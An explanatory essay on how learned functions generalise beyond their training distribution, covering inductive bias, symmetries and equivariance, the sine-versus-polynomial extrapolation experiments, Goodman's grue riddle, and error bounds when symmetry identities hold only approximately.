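# How Learned Behaviour Extends to New Inputs: Identities, Symmetries and Where They Fail

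## Background: training distributions, inductive bias and symmetry

A learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a machine learning system computes after training. For example, the input may be a photograph and the output the name of the animal in it. The target function is the correct mapping, which training is meant to reproduce. Nobody can write down a formula that picks out the cats among all possible photographs, so developers collect examples labelled with the right answers and fit a function to them. The system will later receive inputs unlike any of the examples. Sometimes an equation relates the correct output for such an input to the correct output for a familiar one. Symmetries are the best-known equations of this kind. For example, the correct output for a photograph of a cat is still "cat" when the photograph is turned on its side.

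### Training and the held-out score

Training starts from a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a simple example, the polynomial f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, with input x and weights w₀, w₁, w₂, and so on. A loss function assigns each error a number, which is larger for worse errors. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss over the examples, and ends when further steps barely reduce it. A neural network is a far longer formula with its weights arranged in layers, but the procedure is much the same.

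Training examples come from a source such as a camera, a hospital or a crawl of the web. The training distribution is the probability distribution of the inputs that source supplies. Developers set some examples aside before training and measure the loss on them afterwards. A good score on these held-out examples shows that the system did more than memorise. But the score is an average, in which each kind of input counts in proportion to its frequency in the training distribution. Suppose one photograph in ten thousand from the source is upside down. A classifier that gets every upside-down photograph wrong loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy, which is easy to miss.

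Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the assumption that training and test examples share a distribution a contract, one that deployment often breaks. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the distribution of inputs in actual use, and R for the average loss of a learned function f. Then

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ,

where Δ is the price of the change from P to Q. The held-out score estimates R_P(f). It puts no limit on Δ.

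Fish counting shows how large Δ can be. Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues (2026), in *CFC26*, build systems that count salmon in sonar video. Their models had done well on an earlier benchmark but did worse on other rivers. They then trained a detector with and without footage from the river being tested. At the Mad river in California, the counting error, as a share of the true number of crossings, was 0.33 with that river in the training set and 0.80 without it. Distribution shift does not explain every large error. At the Eel river, the error was 0.80 even with the Eel's own footage in training, probably because the fish there are small and far from the sensor. On two stretches of the Kenai, in Alaska, the error stayed low in every condition. These are single training runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap at the Mad is wide.

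### Out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution makes very improbable or impossible. The definition concerns where an input comes from and does not determine how hard the input is, though people often confuse the two.

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, set up more than 700 tests in which the test materials contained a chemical element, or had a crystal symmetry, that was missing from the training set. The models had to predict formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements. In 85% of the tests that left out a single element, one strong network explained over 95% of the variation. When the missing element was hydrogen or fluorine, it did worse than always guessing the average, although its score on randomly held-out materials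 was close to perfect. Even with a new element or symmetry, most of the test materials lay in regions of the models' representation space that the training data covered well.

Checking whether an input falls outside the convex hull of the training data (the smallest region without dents that contains every training point) is also a poor test of whether the input is new. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about a hundred input dimensions, a fresh example almost never falls inside the hull. Ordinary held-out photographs would then all count as new, so the test could not distinguish them from unfamiliar inputs.

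Sometimes a new input differs from the training data because a familiar feature takes a new value. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast fall outside their usual range, but what counts as a pedestrian does not change.

Other inputs combine familiar features in a new way, as when a system trained on red squares and blue triangles is given a red triangle. Researchers disagree about how impressive success on such inputs is. Some materials researchers described large models' correct predictions for compounds of five or more elements, after training on simpler compounds, as an emergent ability. According to Li and colleagues, others replied that this was to be expected, because the interactions in a complex compound largely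 follow from those in simpler ones.

The correct output for an input can also change. A question about the legal speed limit keeps its wording after parliament amends the law, but the old answer is now wrong. Because the target function has changed, an equation that leads back to the old answers will give outdated ones. This kind of change is usually called concept shift, while covariate shift means that the inputs change but the rule from input to output does not. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) instead applies "concept shift" to the arrival of new classes. Concept shift compares the rule in training with the rule in use, but where the training distribution assigns zero probability, there is no training rule to compare. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the existing definition breaks down in this case.

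For text, it is hard even to tell whether an input falls inside or outside the training distribution. Night and day photographs differ measurably in brightness, but sentences have no comparable scale, and few people outside a laboratory know what its training text contained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests that some models may give the wrong answer when asked whether a pound of lead outweighs a pound of feathers, because such a question could be rare in their training data, though it is an old riddle and some version of it is probably common on the web. The model's own probability for a sentence is not much help as a test either, because it measures the learned function and not the training distribution.

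The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is even harder to define in conversation, because what a user types next depends on the model's last answer, the interface and the task. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that one can always define a probability distribution over all possible inputs, but that this gives no reason to expect future conversations to follow it. *OODBench* (2026) finds the boundary ill-defined for models that take in both images and text, because their training data come from the open web, with no fixed list of categories.

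It is hard to be sure that an input lies outside the training distribution of a model trained on much of the internet, so researchers who need a clear case tend to build one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) started with TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories with practically no spelling mistakes. Training a model only on these stories, letter by letter, exposes it to almost no typos, so a story with typos clearly lies outside its training distribution.

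### Inductive bias

The line f(x) = x passes through the three training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and so does the curve f(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2). At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9, and the training data provide no basis for choosing between them. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one such function rather than another that fits equally well. The idea goes back at least to 1980, when the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than agreement with the training examples (cited in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). Mitchell argued that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorise those examples.

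In the polynomial case, Wilson adds the bias by hand. The loss becomes the misfit to the data plus a penalty, Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1, which penalises a weight on a high power of x much more than the same weight on a low one. If the penalty rises steeply with the power, the curve with the lowest loss through the three points is very nearly the straight line, and the answer at x = 3 comes out close to 3. The model can still represent the curve that gives 9, but that curve has a higher loss.

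A neural network's inductive bias has several sources, most of them less visible than a penalty term. Researchers discuss the architecture most. A convolutional layer, the standard component of many image networks, slides one small filter across the whole picture instead of learning separate weights for each position. If the picture shifts, the layer's output shifts with it, except near the edges, whatever values the weights take. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, show that rotating the picture does not generally produce a rotated copy of the original output.

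The input format also affects how well a model generalises. Li and colleagues tested one model that took a text description of each material as input. It predicted well on random held-out materials but was the worst model in most of the tests on an element left out of training. The other models probably did better because they received each element as a list of properties, such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an unseen element still resembled its neighbours, whereas the text model received only an unfamiliar word.

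The training procedure contributes to inductive bias through the penalty, the update rule and the initial weights. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which a network with well-chosen initial weights learned a linguistic rule from 100 examples, while the same architecture with random initial weights needed about 20,000. They then trained 430 networks of four architectures and found that tuning the initial weights on many related tasks reduced the differences between architectures and sometimes removed them. However, the tuning did not generalize far beyond the tasks it used. In one task, the networks had to infer a rule of remainder arithmetic from a few examples. When the divisors changed from odd numbers in tuning to even numbers in testing, one network's error rose from 0.12 to 0.87.

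Pretraining, a long first round of training on a large general dataset, is also a source of inductive bias, because it sets the starting weights for the later task. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) compared an ordinary image network with a version whose architecture respects rotations by 90 degrees. The version that respects rotations performed better when both were trained from scratch, but slightly worse when both were first pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

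### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

Those rotations are a good first example of a symmetry. Let r be a quarter-turn anticlockwise of a square digital photograph. Applying r twice gives a half-turn, applying it three times (r³) gives a three-quarter turn, and applying it four times restores the original picture. Together with "do nothing", these turns form a group, which here means a set of reversible transformations that contains the result of applying any two in succession and the inverse of each. For example, r³ undoes r. Hölzl and colleagues chose this group because a quarter-turn moves every pixel of a square grid exactly onto another pixel, whereas a 30-degree turn would require new values for points that fall between pixels.

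The orbit of an input x is the set of inputs that the group's elements map it to. For most photographs, this set contains four pictures, x, rx, r²x and r³x, but the orbit of a plain grey square contains only that square. Every picture belongs to exactly one orbit, so the orbits partition the space of inputs.

Now consider two functions on these photographs. One returns the label, "cat". Turning the picture leaves the label as it was, so for every turn g in the group

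f(gx) = f(x).

A function with this property is invariant, which is to say that it is constant on each orbit. Suppose next that somebody has drawn an arrow on the photograph, and that the other function returns the arrow's direction. If the arrow points up and the picture makes a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the arrow points left. The output has turned along with the input:

f(gx) = g f(x).

This function is equivariant. The g on the right turns a direction and the g on the left moves pixels, so they are different operations, but they compose in the same way. If the operation on the outputs does nothing, the second equation becomes the first, so invariance is a special case of equivariance. Cohen and Welling consider equivariance more useful than invariance inside a network. If a layer detects eyes and a mouth but discards their positions and angles, later layers cannot check whether the parts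 form a face.

Either equation can hold for the target function and fail for a learned one, or the reverse. Neither determines how often each member of an orbit appears in the data. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) contrasts baseballs, which appear in photographs at any angle, with coffee mugs, which mostly appear with the handle at the side. An orbit can therefore have one member well inside the training distribution and three far outside it.

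### Three meanings of "invariant"

In physics, an invariant is often a quantity that stays constant over time, which is easy to confuse with the invariance of a label. For example, the height and speed of a frictionless pendulum change as it swings, but its total energy stays the same. Conservation of energy relates successive states of one system, whereas the invariance of a label relates two inputs that need not share any history. Noether's theorem connects the two ideas by deriving conserved quantities from continuous symmetries of the laws of motion, but a conserved quantity is not itself a symmetry.

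In work on changing distributions, a relation is "invariant" if it stays stable across environments, which are training distributions gathered under different conditions. Zhao gives a toy example with two features. The core feature determines the label in every environment, while the other agrees with the label with a probability that varies between environments. In photographs of animals, the core feature could be shape and the other could be background. If nearly all the cows in the training set stand on grass, grass is a good clue for those photographs but not for one of a cow on a beach.

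A classifier can be invariant to rotation but not to changes in background. One that detects cows by checking whether a picture is mostly green gives the same answer when the picture is rotated, so it satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for every rotation g, but it fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

### From a known output to an unknown one

The equations for the label and the arrow are both identities, meaning equations that relate a function's outputs at different inputs, or several of its outputs at one input. If a system labels the upright cat correctly and f(gx) = f(x) holds, the label of the upside-down cat follows, even if the training set contains no upside-down photographs. This inference works only if the identity is true of the new picture, the learned function obeys it there, and the identity connects the new picture to one the system already labels correctly. A developer usually has evidence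 only from the training distribution, where the identity may have held without exception. When can we use an identity seen in training to infer the output for a new input?

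## Why training data alone do not fix behaviour on new inputs

Identities matter because several functions usually fit the training data but differ on new inputs, just as a line and a curve can pass through the same three points. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) worked out how hard it is to tell such functions apart, then tested what makes a trained model follow one rather than another.

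### Observational equivalence

Suppose that all the training inputs come from some window W, such as the interval from −π to π, and that either of two candidate target functions, P₁ and P₂, could have produced the outputs. Aguilar and colleagues call the candidates observationally equivalent on W, to within ε, if their root-mean-square difference over the training distribution is at most ε:

√E[(P₁(x) − P₂(x))²] ≤ ε.

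Outside W the two may differ by any amount.

Now give a statistician n training examples, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in its output, and ask which candidate produced them. The statistician knows both formulas and may use any procedure. Some procedures do well only when one particular candidate is true (always answering "P₁" is an extreme case), so what counts is the chance of a right answer in the less favourable of the two cases. Proposition 1 of the paper caps that chance at

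Φ(√n·ε / (2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 10 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 69%. Guessing gives 50%.

The lower of the two probabilities of success cannot exceed their average, so it is enough to bound the average. Fix the inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Each candidate then predicts a list of n outputs, and the distance S between the two lists is given by S² = Σ(P₁(xᵢ) − P₂(xᵢ))². The best procedure picks the candidate whose list is closer to the observed outputs. It errs only when the noise along the line joining the two lists moves the data more than halfway towards the wrong list, so it succeeds with probability Φ(S/(2σ)). The average of S² over the random inputs is at most nε². Because Φ(S/(2σ)) is an increasing, concave function of S², the average success rate is at most Φ(ε√n/(2σ)).

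Comparing losses on held-out examples is one such procedure. Another is cross-validation, which repeatedly withholds part of the training data and scores each model on that part. Neither can exceed the cap, because both use only examples from the window.

More data from the same window can help. With 10,000 examples instead of 100, the cap rises above 99.9999%, which is effectively no limit. But if the candidates agree exactly on the window, ε is zero and the cap stays at 50% however many examples there are. For example, suppose one function is zero everywhere, and another is zero up to the edge of the window and then climbs steadily. No example from inside the window can distinguish them.

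### The sine experiment

Aguilar and colleagues trained models on sin x between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. The rival candidate was the degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine,

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!.

The sine is 0 at both x = π and x = 3π, while the polynomial is about 0.007 at π and about 796 at 3π. In theory, the exact values of an analytic function like the sine on any interval determine it everywhere, but even a tiny error in those values can make the extension beyond the interval very wrong.

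The models were a small neural network, trained from scratch on 128 noiseless points, and two pretrained models with frozen weights: TabPFN, which makes predictions from small tables of data, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. Each received either the plain input x or the pair (sin x, cos x). The reported error is the average absolute error divided by the average absolute value of the true function, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 100%.

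| Model | Input features | Error on [−π, π] | Error on [π, 3π], sine true | Error on [π, 3π], polynomial true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Small network | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% | 101.0% |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | x | – | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | sin x, cos x | – | 1.0% | 99.8% |

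The two versions of the small network had the same error on the training range, but one had about 500 times the error of the other beyond that range.

The periodic features work because they map new inputs to old ones. The input 3π/2 lies outside the training window [−π, π], but its feature pair (sin x, cos x) is (−1, 0), the same as for −π/2, which lies inside the window. Any function of this pair obeys the identity f(x + 2π) = f(x), which links every point of [π, 3π] to a point in the window. The model could hardly have learned this identity from the training data, because only the window's endpoints lie 2π apart. The person who chose the features supplied it. This is also an easy case, because one of the two features is the target function itself.

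The last column scores the same predictions against the polynomial. Every model with periodic features then has an error of 99.8%. These models learned from sine data, but learning from polynomial data does not help them. Aguilar and colleagues fitted the polynomial's data with SINDy, which searches for a formula with few terms. With sines and cosines as building blocks, the squared error was about 0.000003 inside the window and 0.998 outside, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. With powers of x, SINDy recovered the polynomial and made no measurable error on the new inputs. When SINDy used powers of x to learn from the sine, its error against the sine exceeded 9,999%.

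TimesFM did fairly well on plain x because pretraining had already biased it towards periodic continuations, which happened to suit the sine target. When given data from the polynomial, it still continued them as a sine, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

Proposition 1 does not explain these failures, because the data had no noise and a statistician who knew both formulas could have told them apart. But the network could fit many functions with very low loss, and the one it learned from plain x followed neither the sine nor the polynomial.

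### A power law and an exponential

The functions x² and 4ˣ⁻¹ both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and between those points they never differ by much more than 0.25. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4ˣ⁻¹ is 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 150 noisy examples between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10.

The logarithm of x² is 2 log x, which is a straight line when plotted against log x, while the logarithm of 4ˣ⁻¹ is (x − 1) log 4, which is a straight line when plotted against x. Choosing the horizontal axis for a straight-line fit therefore means choosing between a power law and an exponential. When the power law was true, the fit against log x had an error of 3.2% on the new inputs, and the fit against x had an error above 9,999%. When the exponential was true, the fit against x had an error of 12.8%, and the fit against log x had an error of 99.8%.

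Inside the window, the wrong axis raised errors only from about 1% to 3%. That difference is still a real hint of the correct axis, and with this much data and this little noise, the cap in Proposition 1 is practically 100%. The paper acknowledges that the proposition therefore gives no useful limit for its own small experiments. The experiments do show that a small difference in error inside the window can correspond to an enormous one outside.

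The same choice arises with real data. Kepler's third law makes a planet's orbital period proportional to the distance from its star to the power 1.5, divided by the square root of the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted 1,881 known exoplanets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth–Sun distance, then predicted the periods of 481 planets further out. A straight-line fit to the logarithms gave exponents of 1.493 for distance and −0.493 for mass, with an error of 3.8%. A network given distance and mass without logarithms had an error of 79%. The comparison may somewhat overstate the fit's accuracy, because astronomers often use this law to calculate a planet's distance from its period.

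### Data from just past the boundary

If two candidates give different predictions outside the training range, even a few examples from there may be enough to choose between them. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on the sine function, training on 200 noisy points between −π and 0. They compared four sets of features: the periodic pair, powers of x up to the seventh, powers up to the ninth, and x alone. Cross-validation within the training range selected the periodic pair in 244 of 300 trials and one of the two polynomials in the rest. Scoring the candidates on points between 0 and π instead selected the periodic pair every time.

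That strip was as wide as the training window, and the advantage shrank with narrower strips. A strip 5% as wide as the window, with 100 points in it, led to the right choice in 90% of trials, but one a quarter of that width did so in only 72%, which is worse than cross-validation. For two known candidates, the success rate follows the same formula as before, with the number of points in the strip in place of n and the candidates' difference on the strip in place of ε. The formula now gives the exact rate instead of an upper limit.

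The method needs correct outputs for some inputs outside the training distribution, and often nobody has them. It also rules out only functions that differ from the correct one within the tested range. A function that matches the sine up to 2π and then departs from it would pass a test on the interval from 0 to π.

### Why correct features are not enough

In the power-law experiment, the small network had an error of 83.3% on new inputs even when it received log x and predicted log y. A straight line had an error of 3.2% in the same setting, and TabPFN had an error of 85.4%. The periodic features had mapped the new inputs onto the old ones, but the logarithm only brings them closer together. Log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in testing, so the model still has to continue a line past its last training point. A linear fit does this by construction, but TabPFN's predictions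 stayed within the range of the training outputs.

A more flexible model sometimes does better. When the target was sin x cos 2x and the features were the sines and cosines of x and 2x, the linear fit had an error of about 82% and the network had an error of 2.5%. The linear fit did badly because the target equals ½(sin 3x − sin x), and no weighted sum of those four features produces sin 3x. A network can in effect multiply features together.

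The examples must also cover the space that the features create. In another test, the target depended on several angles, and the network received the sine and cosine of each. With four angles and 81 examples, it did worse than always guessing the average, on both familiar and new inputs. With 625 examples, it explained about 99% of the variation on both. The number of examples needed grew roughly as 4 to the power of the number of angles, so a target of this kind with twenty angles would need about a trillion.

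Partly correct features can improve or worsen results on new inputs. With two angles, a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.258 on new inputs, compared with 0.008 for the exact frequency and 0.554 for plain angles. On the training range, the wrong frequency did no worse than the right one, so the held-out score did not show the problem. With four angles, supplying the correct features for only one, two or three of them was worse than supplying none.

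A network does not always find the right features by itself. Aguilar and colleagues trained a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, on a sequence whose labels repeated every 64 positions, and gave it four frequencies that training could adjust. The error fell to zero on the training positions, but on later positions it averaged 66.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.1. One run therefore found the repetition, and the other two missed it almost entirely.

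### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described an extreme version of the problem in the 1940s and 1950s. His invented word "grue", in the wording collected in *Goodman's original definition of grue*, applies to things examined before a time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. All emeralds would be grue if those examined before t were green and the rest were blue, so no stone has to change colour. If t is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two statements imply different colours for any emerald first examined at t or later.

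The two hypotheses agree exactly on the window, so ε is zero in Aguilar and colleagues' terms, and no number of emeralds from that window will distinguish them.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, explains that Goodman accepted this and asked instead why we regard one regularity as a legitimate basis for prediction and dismiss another that fits the same observations. Goodman called the legitimate ones projectible. An identity that held throughout training raises the same question. The rule "turning a photograph leaves its label unchanged" has a grue-like alternative, "turning a photograph leaves its label unchanged if the photograph dates from before t", and the training photographs, all dating from before t, support both rules.

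### How this differs from no free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, also show that data cannot settle everything. People often cite them for Goodman's point, but they rest on a different argument, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate with bowls of oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible answers for the pair. Any learning algorithm's predictions are completely right in one of the four cases, half right in two and completely wrong in one. If all four are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of one half.

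Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, so choosing the model with the worst cross-validation score is as well justified as choosing the one with the best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging, because treating every assignment of labels as equally likely assumes that the labels already seen carry no information about the others, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In their view, standard methods take a set of hypotheses as an input along with the data, and we can justify the methods relative to that set. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. Roughly, one vector describes the learner and the other describes the targets that actually occur, and the learner does well to the extent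 that the two line up.

Proposition 1 needs only two possible targets, rather than an average over all of them, and both can be as smooth as the sine and its polynomial. Assuming that nearby inputs have similar outputs removes the no-free-lunch result, because the tasted bowls then tell us something about the others, but it rules out neither the sine nor the polynomial. Examples from just past the boundary can separate the sine from the polynomial, but the no-free-lunch average for the inputs still unseen stays at one half. Aguilar and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch result concerns how many functions a learner allows, and Proposition 1 concerns where its data lie. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, since an assumption stronger than smoothness, such as "the target repeats every 2π", could exclude one of the two candidates and so resolve the ambiguity in Proposition 1 as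 well.

### Does simplicity settle the choice?

Goodman argued that a preference for simpler hypotheses favours "green" over "grue" only if one starts with words like "green" and "blue", as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recounts. In those words, the definition of "grue" has to mention a time. But let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would find "green" contrived. Banning words that mention a time would exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* points out that "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" is a perfectly good concept in cosmology.

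The same reversal occurs in the sine experiment. In powers of x, the polynomial has five terms and the sine has infinitely many. In sin x and cos x, the sine has one term, and no formula gives the polynomial, because it never repeats. SINDy is a good test of the objection because it looks for formulas with few terms. From the same sine data, it produced a five-term polynomial using powers of x and a correct periodic formula using sin x and cos x. The periodic formula was longer, at 15 terms, probably because sines and cosines can express the same function in many redundant ways. A learner that counted terms across both representations would therefore have chosen the polynomial, which is wrong. Wilson's penalty on high powers of x has the same limitation, since it favours functions that are simple as polynomials.

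Scorzato gives the general form of the difficulty. For any theory, however complicated, one can define a single quantity Ξ that is zero exactly when all the theory's equations hold, for example by adding up the squares of the amounts by which each equation fails. The whole theory can then be written as "Ξ = 0", which is as short as any theory can be.

Scorzato's solution is to restrict the language. A theory must list the quantities that it treats as directly measurable, and a measurement of each must give a central value with an unbroken range of error around it. Artificial quantities such as Ξ generally fail this requirement. The complexity of a theory is then the length of its shortest formulation in acceptable quantities. Scorzato aims only to describe how scientists choose between theories, and this account may well do so. He explicitly does not try to show that the chosen theory will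 predict better. The restriction also leaves some of the cases above undecided. If x is the angle through which a wheel has turned since the start, a counter can measure the total angle, and looking at the wheel shows its present orientation. Both quantities are directly measurable, but the total angle suggests using powers of x, while the orientation suggests using sin x and cos x.

Goodman favoured "green" because it is entrenched, meaning people have long used it in successful predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls this a rather pessimistic conclusion, because the habit could be a historical accident. Learning theory gives a better reason for starting from a small set of hypotheses, which is that fewer examples are then needed to find nearly the best one in the set. But this justification is relative to the set, as *Statistical learning theory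 and Occam's razor* (2023) stresses, and the best hypothesis will still be poor if all of them are.

The strongest case for simplicity comes from physics. *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators* (Rowan, 2026) takes it as an empirical fact that the equations governing physical systems have few terms and a simple form. Rowan admits that simplicity is hard to define and, as a partial test, rules out expressions that nest one nonlinear function inside another. The sine and the polynomial both pass this test, as do x² and 4ˣ⁻¹.

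Rowan's claim, however, is about differential equations, and there the sine looks better because it satisfies y″ = −y, the equation for a weight bouncing freely on a spring. The polynomial satisfies that equation only with an extra term, x⁹/9!, on the right. But the polynomial also satisfies a shorter equation than either of these, which sets its tenth derivative to zero. A physicist would still choose y″ = −y, because forces cause accelerations and an acceleration is a second derivative. That is a good reason if the data come from a spring, but it depends on a fact about springs that is not in the points between −π and π.

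## What an identity determines and what it leaves open

In the sine experiment, the models with periodic features did well outside the training window because the identity f(x + 2π) = f(x) linked every new input to an old one. The same reasoning works for other identities. It has three premises, and each can fail while the other two hold.

### The three premises

Write f for the learned function and f* for the target function. Let x be a familiar input, and let gx be the new input that a transformation g makes from it. Then:

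- f(gx) = g f(x), because the learned function obeys the identity at gx (the learning premise);
- g f(x) = g f*(x), because the learned function is already correct at x (the connection premise);
- g f*(x) = f*(gx), because the target function obeys the identity at gx (the truth premise).

It follows that f(gx) = f*(gx), so the system is correct on the new input.

For the upside-down cat, a developer can check the connection premise with ordinary labelled photographs of upright cats. They can check the learning premise without labels, by comparing the system's outputs for the upright and upside-down pictures. But nothing the system computes can confirm the truth premise, that a cat is still a cat upside down, so someone has to confirm it from what they know about cats.

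The premises are sufficient for a correct answer but not necessary. A classifier that calls the upright cat a dog, and changes its answer when the picture is rotated, may well label the upside-down cat correctly.

### When the premises hold only approximately

Trained networks rarely satisfy an identity exactly, so it matters how the errors combine. Let d(a, b) be the distance between two outputs, and suppose that g preserves distances, as a rotation preserves the angle between two arrows. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour, so

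d(f(gx), f*(gx)) ≤ d(f(gx), g f(x)) + d(f(x), f*(x)) + d(g f*(x), f*(gx)).

The error at the new input is at most the sum of the terms on the right, which are the errors in the learning, connection and truth premises.

For example, a system might read the direction of an arrow on a page from a photograph. The arrow points to 90° and the system reads 92°, a connection error of 2°. After a quarter-turn, the reading should rise to 182°, but the system gives 185°, a learning error of 3°. The arrow now points to 181° instead of 180° because someone turned the page a degree too far, a truth error of 1°. The three errors add up to a bound of 6°, while the actual error is 185 − 181 = 4°. If the page had stopped a degree short instead, the arrow would point to 179° and the error would be the full 6°.

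The same sum bounds the error for labels. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of upright photographs and changes its answer on 3% of them when they are rotated, and that the correct label changes for 1%. It then mislabels at most 6% of the rotated photographs.

*LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) proves a version for average losses. The average loss on transformed data is at most the average loss on the original data plus a constant times the average size of f(gx) − g f(x). The constant is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the output. The result requires the loss to stay the same when g acts on both the prediction and the correct answer. It limits Δ, the added loss from moving to a new distribution, when the new distribution consists of transformed copies of the old one. The held-out score alone does not limit Δ. The bound has no term for the truth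 premise because it assumes that the correct output for a transformed input is the transformed old output. If that assumption is false for the task, the bound limits a loss measured against incorrect outputs.

Errors grow faster when g magnifies distances. Under the identity f(2x) = 2f(x), each doubling of the input doubles the connection error, so an error of 0.01 at x = 1 becomes about 10 at x = 1,024.

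Repeated prediction has the same problem. A world model predicts the next state of an environment and then takes its own prediction as the next input. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) compares such a model's error on an input with its error on a transformed copy. Let η_E be the amount by which the encoder, the part that reads the input, breaks the symmetry, η_f the amount by which the predictor breaks it at each step, and L the most by which the predictor can magnify a difference. After t steps the two errors differ by at most

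L^t·η_E + η_f·(1 + L + … + L^(t−1)),

plus a small term for the target. When L is 1, this is η_E + t·η_f, which grows slowly. When L is 2, seven steps already give 128η_E + 127η_f. In 14 checks on tasks where L was close to 1, the measured discrepancy had a median of 1.1% and a maximum of 4.1%. Those predictions ran for fewer than eight steps, so the figures are little guide to long ones.

### One measurement and a rotation

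Which new values an identity determines depends on which inputs it links to known ones. Suppose the force F on a particle in a plane rotates with the particle's position, so that F(gx) = g F(x) for every rotation g about the origin. The force measured at (1, 0) is (−2, 0), a pull of two units towards the origin. A quarter-turn anticlockwise takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the force there is (0, −2). This one measurement determines the force at every point of the unit circle, where the force at angle θ is (−2 cos θ, −2 sin θ).

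The rotation identity and the measurement at (1, 0) do not determine the force at (3, 0). Rotations preserve the distance from the origin, so no rotation takes (1, 0) to (3, 0), and the two points lie on different orbits. A spring whose pull equals twice the distance gives (−6, 0) at (3, 0), while a pull that weakens with the square of the distance gives (−2/9, 0). Both forces respect rotation and match the measured value of (−2, 0) at (1, 0). A network could therefore obey the rotation identity exactly and be right at (1, 0), but still be badly wrong at (3, 0).

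If F also satisfies the scaling identity F(sx) = s F(x) for every positive number s, then F(3, 0) = 3 × (−2, 0) = (−6, 0). Every point other than the origin is a rotated and scaled copy of (1, 0), so the single measurement now fixes the force at all of them. But if the true scaling identity is F(sx) = F(x)/s², the same measurement gives F(3, 0) = (−2/9, 0). No number of measurements on the circle of radius 1 can show which scaling identity is true.

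At the origin no measurement is necessary. Every rotation leaves the origin in place, so F(0) = g F(0) for every g, and the only vector that all rotations leave unchanged is zero. (A force that grows without limit near the origin, such as the inverse-square one, has no natural value there anyway.)

*Aromatic Butcher Series* (2013) states the general rule that an equivariant quantity can take any value at a point, as long as that value is unchanged by every transformation that leaves the point in place. Equivariance then determines the value at every other point of the orbit. Only the rotation that does nothing leaves (1, 0) in place, so a measurement of (−2, 1), which has a sideways part, would have been equally consistent with the symmetry. If the force is also equivariant under the reflection that takes (x, y) to (x, −y), the sideways part at (1, 0) must equal its own negative, so it is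 zero.

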